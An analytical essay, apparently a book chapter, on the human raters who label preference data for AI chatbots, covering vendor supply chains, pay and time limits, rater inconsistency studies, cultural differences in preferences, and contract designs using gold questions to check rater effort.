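GlobalLogic, an engineering company owned by Hitachi, supplies Google with people who rate its AI products, and it expanded this workforce quickly. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade, answered a message from a recruiter looking for teachers and became one of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters" in May 2023. By the summer the company was hiring up to 20 people a week, and when that was not enough it turned to staffing agencies. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) puts the group at around 1,800 in February 2025. By the time Fraizer wrote in May, it had shrunk to about 1,400 after hundreds of layoffs.

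At least seven subcontractors supply GlobalLogic with workers, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. The two groups suspect that GlobalLogic uses the arrangement to make subcontractors bid against each other on labour costs. Fraizer found that agency workers got about two-thirds of their colleagues' wages after the agency took its cut. In WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli describes a longer chain, in which a US company hands recruitment to a Chinese platform, which hands it to a Japanese one. The developer at the top of such a chain is unlikely to know how the company at the bottom chose its workers.

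It is easier to specify raters' credentials than their competence. GlobalLogic's super raters usually have a master's degree or a doctorate and earn $20 an hour or more, while generalists start at $16, yet Fraizer reports that they do the same kind of work. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted experts in specific areas of biology, but that everyone got the same assignments regardless of degree, except for one task. If a client pays for "raters with doctorates", the contract would allow a historian to rate the ibuprofen answers, even if the client expected a pharmacologist.

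Mercor, one of the largest vendors of expert work, began in 2023 as a recruitment platform that matched technology companies with engineers overseas. It shifted to supplying professionals to produce training data because so many AI developers asked for them, according to 科技迷M (2026) in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and offered as much as $250 an hour for a dermatologist and $150 for a poet.

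Software does the first screening. In a profile of Mercor, Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, describes a 20-minute video interview in which an AI voice agent reads the candidate's CV, asks follow-up questions and assesses reasoning, expertise and clarity of speech. Candidates can retake it up to three times. Mercor then reuses a successful result for other compatible roles, so a physician who has passed once need not requalify for each project. This lets Mercor fill orders quickly, but it also means that one lucky interview can put someone into several projects. If an unsuitable candidate had a 20% chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, three retakes would raise the chance of passing at least once from 20% to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). Real attempts are not independent, and Mercor may catch weak raters later. But speaking well in an interview is a different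 skill from patiently checking two written answers, and a client can find out how well the interview predicts labelling quality only by comparing interview results with the quality of the labels.

The way vendors recruit also affects who becomes a rater. Mercor pays $250 for a successful referral, which probably makes new recruits resemble the old ones. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals who have been through layoffs, underemployed writers, people working a second job in the evening and recent graduates with advanced degrees. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and many valued work they could do from home. These people may be excellent raters, but they are not a random sample of the public or of their professions. This should matter little when they judge whether ibuprofen raises blood pressure, but it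 might matter a good deal when they judge the right tone for an answer to someone who has just lost a job.

### What raters don't know about the job

Katya, a pseudonymous contractor interviewed for the article by 科技迷M, applied to Mercor after losing her content marketing work to AI. An AI called Melvin interviewed her. She then signed a contract that required monitoring software on her computer, and joined a Slack channel of several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them and long checklists of what made an answer ideal. Managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was helping to train or what the project was for. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

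Mercor's contractors work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Another contractor, Katie Williams, told Mint that she had applied for what looked like a video editing job without being sure what it involved. She ended up writing captions for clips and rating AI-generated videos.

A rater needs to know what the model will be used for. Three sentences about ibuprofen may be ideal in a phone app for the public and far too little in a reference tool for nurses. A rater who isn't told which it is has to imagine a user, and the next rater may imagine a different one. Coyne's worry that vague guidelines will lead each rater to apply a different standard applies to vague briefings too. Some of what looks like noise in the labels could be disagreement about who the answer is for. For example, on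 her next project Katya judged conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam, and one criterion was whether the tone was appropriate. Correcting every mistake might suit a language tutor but would be tiresome in a general assistant.

The client has good reason for secrecy, since a competitor who saw its guidelines and prompts would learn what it is working on. Hiding its name may also improve the labels. A rater who knows she works for Google or xAI might reward what she thinks the company likes, or rate its responses lower because of something else it did. The client can still ask the vendor to describe the product and its users to raters without saying who makes it.

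Raters can fill some gaps by asking each other, if the vendor lets them. In January 2025, Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later, Fraizer reports, the company banned those channels during working hours, and it later fired Levario. The union alleged in a complaint to the US labour board that this was illegal retaliation. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, while Google told both reporters that Hitachi, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions. Fraizer adds that GlobalLogic expects its content moderators to be 97% accurate but no longer lets them ask each other too many questions.

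Whether discussion among raters makes labels worse depends on what the client wants. Raters who discuss a hard case can correct each other's misreadings, but they can also all adopt the view of whoever replies first. A firm that then counts their votes as independent will be overconfident in the result. If a vendor shuts down the raters' chat to discourage a union, it changes how much they influence each other's labels without anyone having considered what is best for the data.

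### Time limits, training and expertise

The fullest account of these conditions is the survey behind *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) released that September. It covers 160 US data workers at 28 vendors, 15 of whom also gave interviews. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then spread it through social media and workers' networks. In the invitation, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, TechEquity and AWU-CWA told people that the results would support organisations trying to build worker power, so people with grievances were probably more likely to take part. The respondents include content moderators and people who rate search results as well as people who compare chatbot answers. Some of the report's figures are also inconsistent, with the share of independent contractors given as 23% in one place and 19% in another. The survey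 is good evidence that certain conditions exist at several vendors, but it only weakly indicates how common they are.

Of these respondents, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of that group said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. A rater for the vendor Telus said he had five minutes to judge whether a YouTube video, which might last three hours, broke the rules, and was paid for five minutes if he took ten. At the $14 an hour that other Telus raters reported, taking ten minutes would cut his effective rate to $7. A former worker on Outlier, Scale AI's gig platform, had five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. On some Outlier projects, tasks expired after an hour, and workers who had not finished were paid nothing.

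Time limits protect the vendor's margin and help it win work. One GlobalLogic subcontractor recalled a meeting in which the man in charge of all its rating projects for Google told workers to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project. So part of the pressure on raters may come from the client's search for a cheaper supplier.

Suppose looking up ibuprofen takes four minutes and the time limit is three. A careful rater can work the extra minute unpaid, skip the task or guess. Over 60% of the survey's respondents said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because of the limits. If careful raters skip the long answers, raters who are willing to rush will judge more of them. Raters in a hurry might well judge by length and fluency, which would bias their ratings in the same direction instead of adding random error.

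That chain of events is plausible, but only the first part has much evidence behind it. The workers document the limits, the unpaid overruns and their belief that accuracy suffers, but they don't compare labels made with and without a limit. Some comparisons do take only a minute, and a vendor that pays by the hour has to guard against people who log more time than they need. A firm could find out whether time limits affect its own labels with the same kind of randomised trial as for guidelines, varying the limit instead of the wording.

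Vendors also monitor raters to check that the labels come from people. Mercor told Mint that its time-tracking software checks that contractors are working and are not using AI to critique AI, which it had caught some of them doing. Receiving chatbot output in place of human judgement is a serious problem for a client, which would struggle to detect it on its own. The monitoring places a burden on workers. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists automated proctoring and software that captures screenshots among the systems involved in lawsuits against the company.

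Raters in the survey also complained about their training. Only 15% called it highly effective, and 46% said that at least several times a week they got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. A fact checker in Florida described instructions that were revised three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of all poor or unusable work. That is one person's guess, but when a firm rejects a batch, some of the fault may lie in the instructions it wrote.

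When a project ends, much of the raters' training goes to waste. In November 2025 Mercor closed Musen, a project involving thousands of workers, citing changes in its scope. Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, reports that Mercor then offered the workers a new project at $16 an hour instead of $21. GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025, after several had complained about unequal pay, according to AFP. Experienced raters know the client's answers to hard cases, including answers that were never added to the guidelines. If these raters leave, their replacements may need calibration, and the two groups' labels may follow different unwritten rules.

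Google's raters also had to work outside their fields. Android Authority reports that GlobalLogic's raters used to have guidelines to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics. In late 2024 Google changed the rule and asked them to rate the parts they understood. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024) quotes Google's defence that a rater without the relevant knowledge can still give useful feedback on things like formatting. Google added that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work.

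The defence is reasonable if raters score formatting and accuracy separately and can leave accuracy blank, but not if they have to name one answer as better overall. A rater who knows nothing about medicines may choose answer B for its tidy headings, and her choice then counts in favour of the whole answer, including its false claim about blood pressure. Google's second point also matters. If Google used these ratings only to measure its systems, they didn't train a reward model, and the rule change affected Google's assessment of Gemini more than Gemini itself.

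### Surge AI's own rules

Clients' guidelines never cover every case. When many raters run into the same gap and a deadline is close, the vendor has a strong incentive to write its own rule. Surge AI, which hires contractors through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech, is the best-known example because two of its documents reached the press in 2025.

The vendor Surge had a spreadsheet of websites that workers should use or avoid while helping to refine Anthropic's model Claude. Surge left it in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed this out, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. The approved sites included Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the banned sites included *The New York Times* and Reddit, according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's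 AI*. Anthropic said that Surge had created the spreadsheet without Anthropic's involvement and that Anthropic had not known it existed. Surge declined to comment on that point.

If Anthropic's account is right, its vendor was deciding what counted as a reliable source for its model without Anthropic's knowledge. The list would probably have helped with the ibuprofen question, since a rater who consults a medical journal is more likely to catch the error than one who consults a forum. A ban on a major newspaper could matter more for questions about politics. Surge may have been worried about copyright rather than reliability, but a rater checking a claim would face the same restriction.

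The other document, which the magazine Inc. obtained, contained safety guidelines on subjects from medical advice to hate speech. Under these guidelines, as Futurism describes them, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay about gay people all wanting to push an agenda, but may tell a joke about gay people that doesn't insult them or put them at risk. It should not answer the question "how do I break into an office building?", but may explain in general terms how people avoid security and look for unsecured entrances. Reasonable people could set each of these limits differently. Raters who applied Surge's limits would be an extension, in Coyne's sense, of Surge's staff, whom the developer may never have met.

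Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, and that its examples were deliberately provocative so that models would learn what danger looks like. The document was last updated in July 2024, about a year before the report, so "several years old" can only refer to when Surge began it. Outsiders can't check the claim about internal research, but if it is true, the lines may never have affected a client's data. Futurism's account doesn't connect any of them to a particular label or to something Claude wrote. The document shows what kind of decision a vendor can make, but the website list is better evidence that a vendor made one on a client's project.

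### When developers share a vendor

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have been clients of Mercor. Scale AI supplied contractors for OpenAI's InstructGPT and later for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. Developers also divide their work among several vendors. Shannon Wait, a union organiser, estimates that Google may use up to 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. The same people may therefore have shaped some of the behaviour of competing companies' models.

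Shared raters make agreement between models less informative. Suppose two developers each have a one in five chance of ranking the ibuprofen answers wrongly. If their raters have nothing in common, both will be wrong about one time in 25. If they use the same raters under the same guidelines, both could be wrong as often as one time in five. A firm that checked its reward model against its competitor's would then find reassuring agreement. Separate guidelines should reduce the overlap. Similar answers from two chatbots don't prove that they shared raters, because developers also train on much of the same web text.

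A shared vendor also holds secrets from several competitors. In 2026 Mercor said it had been affected by an attack linked to the open-source project LiteLLM. A sample of the allegedly stolen data included material from Slack and videos of conversations between Mercor's AI systems and its workers. Futurism concludes that the theft very likely exposed sensitive information from the companies that hired Mercor.

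A client's confidential material can be similarly exposed without any theft if a competitor owns part of the vendor. In 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI. Meta's rivals, whenever they placed an order with Scale, were then sending prompts, guidelines and perhaps answers from unreleased models to a company in which a competitor had a large stake. Even if Scale had strict internal barriers, rivals would have to take its word that they worked.

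Scale laid off 200 employees and 500 contractors in July 2025 and steered many of them to gig work on Outlier, according to the newsletter Breaking Even This Week, a secondary source. In October it closed its team of generalist contractors in Dallas and moved further towards technical and expert work. A dataset from early 2025 and one from 2026 may therefore come from very different groups of people, even if both name Scale as the vendor.

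## What individual raters bring to each comparison

Two raters from the same agency, with the same guidelines and time limit, can still choose different answers. Raters differ in what they know, how carefully they read, what they enjoy reading and what they think a user needs, and each preference label reflects a combination of these factors.

### Four routes to answer B

Suppose four raters all prefer answer B, which is half a page long and wrongly says that ibuprofen has no effect on blood pressure. The first has never heard that it does. The second suspects a mistake but has no time to look it up. The third likes B because it is long and confidently written. The fourth knows the claim is false but picks B anyway, because she thinks a person in pain mainly needs to know how much to take and when, and will find the warning on the packet.

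Raters who choose B out of ignorance or haste make an error, which they would take back if shown a reliable page about the drug. A rater who knows the facts and still chooses B has a preference. The firm may overrule it, and on a medical question it probably should, but more facts won't change her mind. A rater who likes a long answer may simply enjoy detail, which is a preference, or may wrongly take length as a sign that the writer knew the subject, which is an error.

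A firm could estimate how many votes come from each route by changing one thing at a time. For example, 60 out of 100 raters might choose B. The firm then shows the same answers to 100 new raters with a note saying that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and 35 choose B. It shows another 100 raters the note, B, and a version of A padded to half a page with no new information, and 20 choose B. Lack of knowledge or time would explain about 25 of the original 60 votes, and length about 15. The other 20 would come from raters who want the dosing schedule despite the error, and from some misclicks. With only the note added, the reward model would score B 0.62 below A instead of 0.41 above it.

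### How settled a rater's opinion is

All four of these raters had a reason for choosing B. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters have much less reason for their answers, and they place responses on a spectrum. A non-attitude, at one end, is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to click something. A constructed preference, in the middle, is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever catches her attention, and it might be different tomorrow. A genuine preference, at the other end, stays the same over time and under different wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues treat mistakes caused by the task itself, such as misreading the scale, as a separate category.

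The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than answering such questions, especially when one answer is plainly better. They worry more about questions of value, such as whether an answer about a controversial person is fair.

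They looked for unstable opinions in two datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the answers on a slider from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). Neither dataset consists of simple A-or-B labels, and PluriHarms raters saw no answers, so both are only indirect evidence about preference labels.

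Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), compared with 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure is uncertain, because 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent in a robustness check in the same paper that used the same similarity threshold. The threshold also applies only to the prompts, and just 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In the rest, the rater may have liked one answer better.

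The cleanest evidence is 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache at 89 and 15. A rater scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

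Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as task errors and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They put all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries under non-attitudes because they could not imagine a stable preference about such things. They chose the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the shares do not measure how common non-attitudes are among ordinary labels.

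PluriHarms compared raters' scores for three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. In 17% of these comparisons, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request in other technical terms. On average, raters scored the two versions at 80 and 65. But for a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues see the reactor scores as constructed preferences. The scores could equally come from ignorance, since someone who knows nothing about reactors may not realise that the two requests are equivalent.

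Raters may also be less attached to their choices than their written reasons suggest. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which the researcher secretly swaps the option a person chose for the one they rejected. Of 50 online raters who each had four choices swapped, 39 noticed none of the swaps. Some raters then justified the answer they had rejected, while others gave reasons that still fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered something of it. Raters who missed a swap may still have had good reasons for their first choice and forgotten them. But a firm that collects a sentence or two of explanation with each label, as the HelpSteer3 project did, should not assume that the explanation produced the choice.

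### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that unstable answers do more damage than random error would. They report that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

For this test they used another measure of inconsistency. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

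inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same number of her scores.

A value near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do overall, while a value well below 1 means that she gives similar scores to requests on the same theme. The raters are then split at the median.

The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and across raters the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more lenient, so their errors lower the average harm score instead of cancelling out. Dropping the inconsistent half would raise the whole group's average by about 6.6 points, not the 13.2 points they attribute to filtering, which is the gap between the two halves.

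The figure of 18.6% is also hard to reproduce. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11 (7.3%). Only the two counts added together come close to 18.6%. Even 11.3% would matter to a firm, but dropping half the raters at random would also reverse some verdicts, so a firm would need to compare the two rates.

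PluriHarms also makes reversals likely because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests. They aimed for 64% of the requests to fall between 0.4 and 0.6 on a planned harm scale from 0 to 1. If 55% of all raters consider a request harmful, a panel of five will still find it harmless about 41% of the time. Most pairs of chatbot answers probably split raters less evenly, though a firm that deliberately collects labels on hard cases could see similar reversals.

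More seriously, the measure can penalise careful reading. Li and colleagues had a model write versions of each request that ranged from benign to clearly harmful, so requests on the same theme differ in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater gives five requests about self-harm scores between 90 and 95 because she thinks the whole subject is dangerous. Another gives them scores from 20 to 95 because some are questions about warning signs and others are requests for methods. If their scores elsewhere vary about equally, the second rater counts as less consistent, although she has read the requests more closely. The link with leniency may also be partly an artefact, because a strict rater who gives nearly everything on a harmful theme close to 100 has little room to vary.

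So the filter may remove noise, but it also removes people who hold a particular view, because it drops lenient raters more often than strict ones. It is unlikely to remove most of any one demographic group, since age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues tested barely predicted inconsistency. Losing lenient raters may be acceptable under what Coyne calls extension, if the stricter half agrees with the firm's staff, but not when the labels are meant as evidence of what the public considers harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering makes a better reward model.

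A consistency filter would also miss most of the votes for answer B. A rater who has never heard that ibuprofen affects blood pressure will choose B every time, and so will one who likes long answers or one who thinks patients need a dosing schedule. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise part of this limit, which is that raters who understand "helpful" differently can each be perfectly consistent. The firm would have to interview raters or compare groups statistically to find these differences.

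A better test of stability is to show raters the same pair twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 job. The repeats are good value for judging a whole batch, but there are too few to judge one rater precisely. A rater who agrees with herself on 16 of 20 repeats might have a true self-agreement rate anywhere from about 60% to over 90%.

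### Differences between people and countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) created *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to study how raters differ. They recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples meant to be representative of the UK and the US. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then talked with 21 models, sometimes on any subject they liked and sometimes on something important to them or controversial where they lived. They scored the answers without guidelines on what made one good.

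Nearly everyone said that an assistant should be factual, fluent and helpful. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their own values, and their scores for this varied widely around an average of 54 out of 100. People who asked the models the same question, such as whether God exists, scored the answers differently.

Rankings of the models also depended on where the raters came from. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. One version of Llama fell seven places in Asia, and one version of Mistral rose seven in Africa. These shifts can't all be attributed to regional taste, because people chose their own topics and a model may be better at some topics than others. Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings from random groups of 100 people were very noisy. The models date from 2023, so the exact places matter less than the general pattern.

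No model was most people's favourite. In the US sample, the most popular one would be a participant's favourite out of four about 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The choice of raters also affected who was satisfied. Kirk and colleagues picked one model using only the ratings of 100 white participants and another using the ratings of 100 representative participants. The first appeared to suit the US sample as a whole at least as well as the second, but it suited non-white participants less well.

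A larger study from Meta, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), held the answers fixed. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, with four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers to represent two opposite values and a balance between them, such as one that drew on religious tradition, one that was secular and one in the middle. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3.

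Scores in all five countries clustered around the balanced answers, but in each country substantial shares of people leaned in each direction. Picking raters by country will therefore still produce a wide range of views. The study's design probably made the differences easier to see than in ordinary labelling, because the researchers wrote the answers to contrast on values and left out cases where people preferred the Llama answer.

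When Zhang and colleagues put the same prompts to 21 models in English, the answers were almost all secular and individualistic. Only 41% of participants' scores fell in the range that the models covered. Most sets of four answers sampled from a model had none that reflected tradition, and most had none that put security first. This limits what raters can contribute. A deeply religious rater who sees two secular replies to a message about grief can only say which she dislikes less. The researchers got more varied options by asking one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, which raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

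A rater's background is a weak predictor of her choices. In *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in harm scores, or 6.9% when they let the traits interact. Features of the request itself, such as whether it involved harm to a child, explained 27.3%. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed how raters disagreed about the same text. In three datasets of offensiveness judgements, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of this disagreement. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

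A rater's background can be nearly useless for predicting their individual choices and still determine which answer a pool prefers. Suppose a pool contains two equally large groups, and 60% of the first group prefers answer B but only 40% of the second does. Group membership then explains just 4% of the variation in individual choices, since the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two people from the same group agree 52% of the time, and two from different groups agree 48% of the time. But a firm that hired only from the first group would train its reward model to score B higher, while a firm that hired only from the second would train it to score A higher. This is why a vendor's switch to a new agency or region matters even when raters vary much more within groups than between them.

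### Length, lists and confidence

Some preferences may be common enough to appear in almost any pool of raters. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues tested whether the form of an answer predicted its score. Answers scored higher if they were longer, used numbered lists, or ended in a question, such as an offer to say more. They scored lower if they contained line breaks or disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and lower still if they refused outright.

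Together these features explained 6% of the variation in scores. The researchers had told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from distorting the ratings, so length might well matter more when one answer is three sentences and another is half a page. The result is only a correlation. Longer answers may have scored higher because they contained more useful information, and refusals may have scored lower because people didn't get what they asked for.

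A firm's instructions also affect whether raters reward confidence. Anthropic's reward models gave the higher score to the fluent but wrong answer about US elections, while OpenAI suspected that asking contractors for humility had led them to reward hedging. Guidelines may therefore be able to reduce raters' preference for confident answers, at least when raters have time to notice what an answer is confident about.

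To measure raters' taste for a style, a firm needs pairs of answers that differ only in style. It could present one correct answer with and without headings, or replace "may raise blood pressure" with "raises blood pressure". About 800 independent comparisons would usually be enough to detect a true preference of 55% for one version. That preference gives the favoured style a lead of ln(55/45), or about 0.20, in reward score. If the reward model adds style and substance together, this lead reverses the order of two answers only when the better one would otherwise win less than 55% of the votes. Headings could therefore decide the outcome for an answer with an error about ibuprofen if hardly any raters noticed the error, but not if most did.

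### Whether stress changes what raters reward

A rater's preferences might also change over a working day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress and repeated exposure to distressing material shift what raters reward. They expect strained raters to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user without conditions and take longer to suggest practical help. If many raters work under similar pressure, their preferences would shift in the same direction.

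If a share f of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With 20% of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, which gives the comforting answer a lead of 0.12 in reward. Training the policy against the reward model can enlarge this preference. In the ideal case, the odds of the comforting answer rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

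Shared conditions would also make the data less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, give about as much information as 48 independent raters. All three inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured the correlation among people who compare chatbot answers.

The hypothesis is untested, as the paper proposing it acknowledges. Most of the paper's evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material for long periods. Vendors may give the same people preference work, and some preference tasks involve abuse or suicide, but neither fact shows that strain changes raters' choices. The direction of any effect is also uncertain. A tired rater might prefer comforting answers, get impatient with them, or just pick the longer answer.

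Only one of their five predictions is directly about raters, whose preference for validating answers should grow as exposure accumulates. Testing it requires records that firms and vendors don't share. The other four concern how trained models behave, which could have other causes, such as a company's decision to make its assistant warmer. Their proposed pilot study would check whether the features they look for can be measured reliably in three versions of an open model, Tülu 3. It would not test the effect of stress, and another model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3's training.

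A vendor could run a more direct test with information it already has by placing the same pairs at random points in the shift and after different kinds of work, then comparing each rater's choices. The order has to be random because a change late in the day might otherwise only mean that harder prompts arrived in the afternoon.

### Raters who use AI, and the case of "delve"

Some raters ask a chatbot to make the comparison for them. Mercor has said that it caught contractors doing this, and Kirk and colleagues discouraged PRISM participants from using language models to write their survey answers. Depending on the question, this can make the labels more or less accurate. Suppose 60% of raters would choose the accurate answer A on their own, but 25 out of 100 paste the pair into the same chatbot and submit its choice. If the chatbot detects B's false claim about blood pressure, A's share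 rises from 60% to 70%. If it chooses B because B is longer, A's share falls to 45% and B gets the majority.

A rater who consults AI on a question of fact may produce a better label than one who guesses. But if 25 raters consult the same model on a question of taste, such as the right tone for a condolence letter, the firm counts one model's opinion as the judgement of 25 people. It has paid for human judgement and received AI feedback, without knowing which model supplied it or what instructions the model had.

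Raters might also pass on their own way of speaking. One popular explanation for chatbots' frequent use of words such as "delve" is that many raters come from places where the word is common in formal English, and that they reward prose that sounds right to them. This is possible because a small but steady preference is enough to give a word a positive weight in the reward model, just as a 53% majority gave the comforting answer a lead. The policy may then use the word far more often than any rater would.

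There are several reasons to doubt that models picked up "delve" from raters who use the word. Raters choose between whole answers, and one verb is a tiny part of a half-page answer. Both answers usually come from a model, so the model must already use the word before a rater can reward it. Raters may also like a formal tone in general, and so reward "delve" only because it appears in formal answers. And a model trained on another model's writing or preferences can pick up its habits even if none of the developer's raters use the word. PRISM's regional differences don't settle the question, since they concern which models people preferred, not which words.

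Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. Counting "delve" in a model's answers immediately before and after preference training would show whether that training makes the word more frequent. Raters from different countries could then choose between versions of an answer that differ only in that word. If raters who use "delve" themselves choose it more often than the others do, their language habits are a plausible cause. If all the raters like it equally, the preference is a shared taste in style, and recruiting raters elsewhere would make little difference.

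## Paying and checking raters

A firm has to decide which raters to pay and keep. It can see which answer a rater picked, but not whether she read both answers, just picked the longer one or asked a chatbot. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here, the firm) pays an agent (the rater) for effort it can't observe, so it has to base the pay on something it can. For preference labels, firms usually measure how often a rater's choices match the firm's, other raters' or her own earlier ones. Raters who know this have a reason to produce matches, which they can do without reading carefully.

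### What it takes to make care pay

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), written by overlapping teams, apply this idea to preference labels. In both, the firm offers a contract, and the rater then decides how much care to take. In the simplest version, she gives each pair her full attention with some probability and otherwise picks a response at random. Paying more attention takes more effort, and each increase takes more effort than the last.

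A firm can't base a rater's pay directly on her attention, so it checks n of her labels and pays her according to the result. A bonus contract pays a base wage, plus a fixed sum if she passes. A linear contract pays more for every check she passes.

Suppose it takes four minutes to compare two answers carefully and half a minute to guess. The firm mixes in 20 gold questions, and a careful rater matches the firm's answer on 85% of them. A rater who coasts reads 43% of the pairs and guesses the rest, so she matches 0.43 × 0.85 + 0.57 × 0.5, or 65%. Coasting saves her about 200 minutes on 100 pairs, worth $60 if she values her time at $18 an hour. If she gets a bonus for matching at least 15 of the 20, she earns it 93% of the time by working carefully and 25% of the time by coasting. The bonus therefore has to be at least $60/0.69, or about $87, to make careful work worth her time. With only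 two gold questions, both of which she must get right, her chance of the bonus is 72% if she is careful and 42% if she coasts, and the bonus would have to be $200.

More gold questions make the bonus cheaper, but a rater can also choose a level of care between these two. If the firm uses 200 gold questions and keeps the pass mark at 75%, luck matters less, so she can let her match rate slip from 85% to about 79% and still have a 93% chance of the bonus.

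The main theorem in the golden-questions paper depends on this response. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that some bonus contract gets the rater to choose exactly the level of care the firm would pick if it could see her effort. But the variance in whether she gets the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and in the worst case no bonus contract that induces this level of care makes it shrink faster. If her effort were fixed, the variance would shrink exponentially. In the model, this variance costs the firm money because raters dislike risk and want to be compensated for it.

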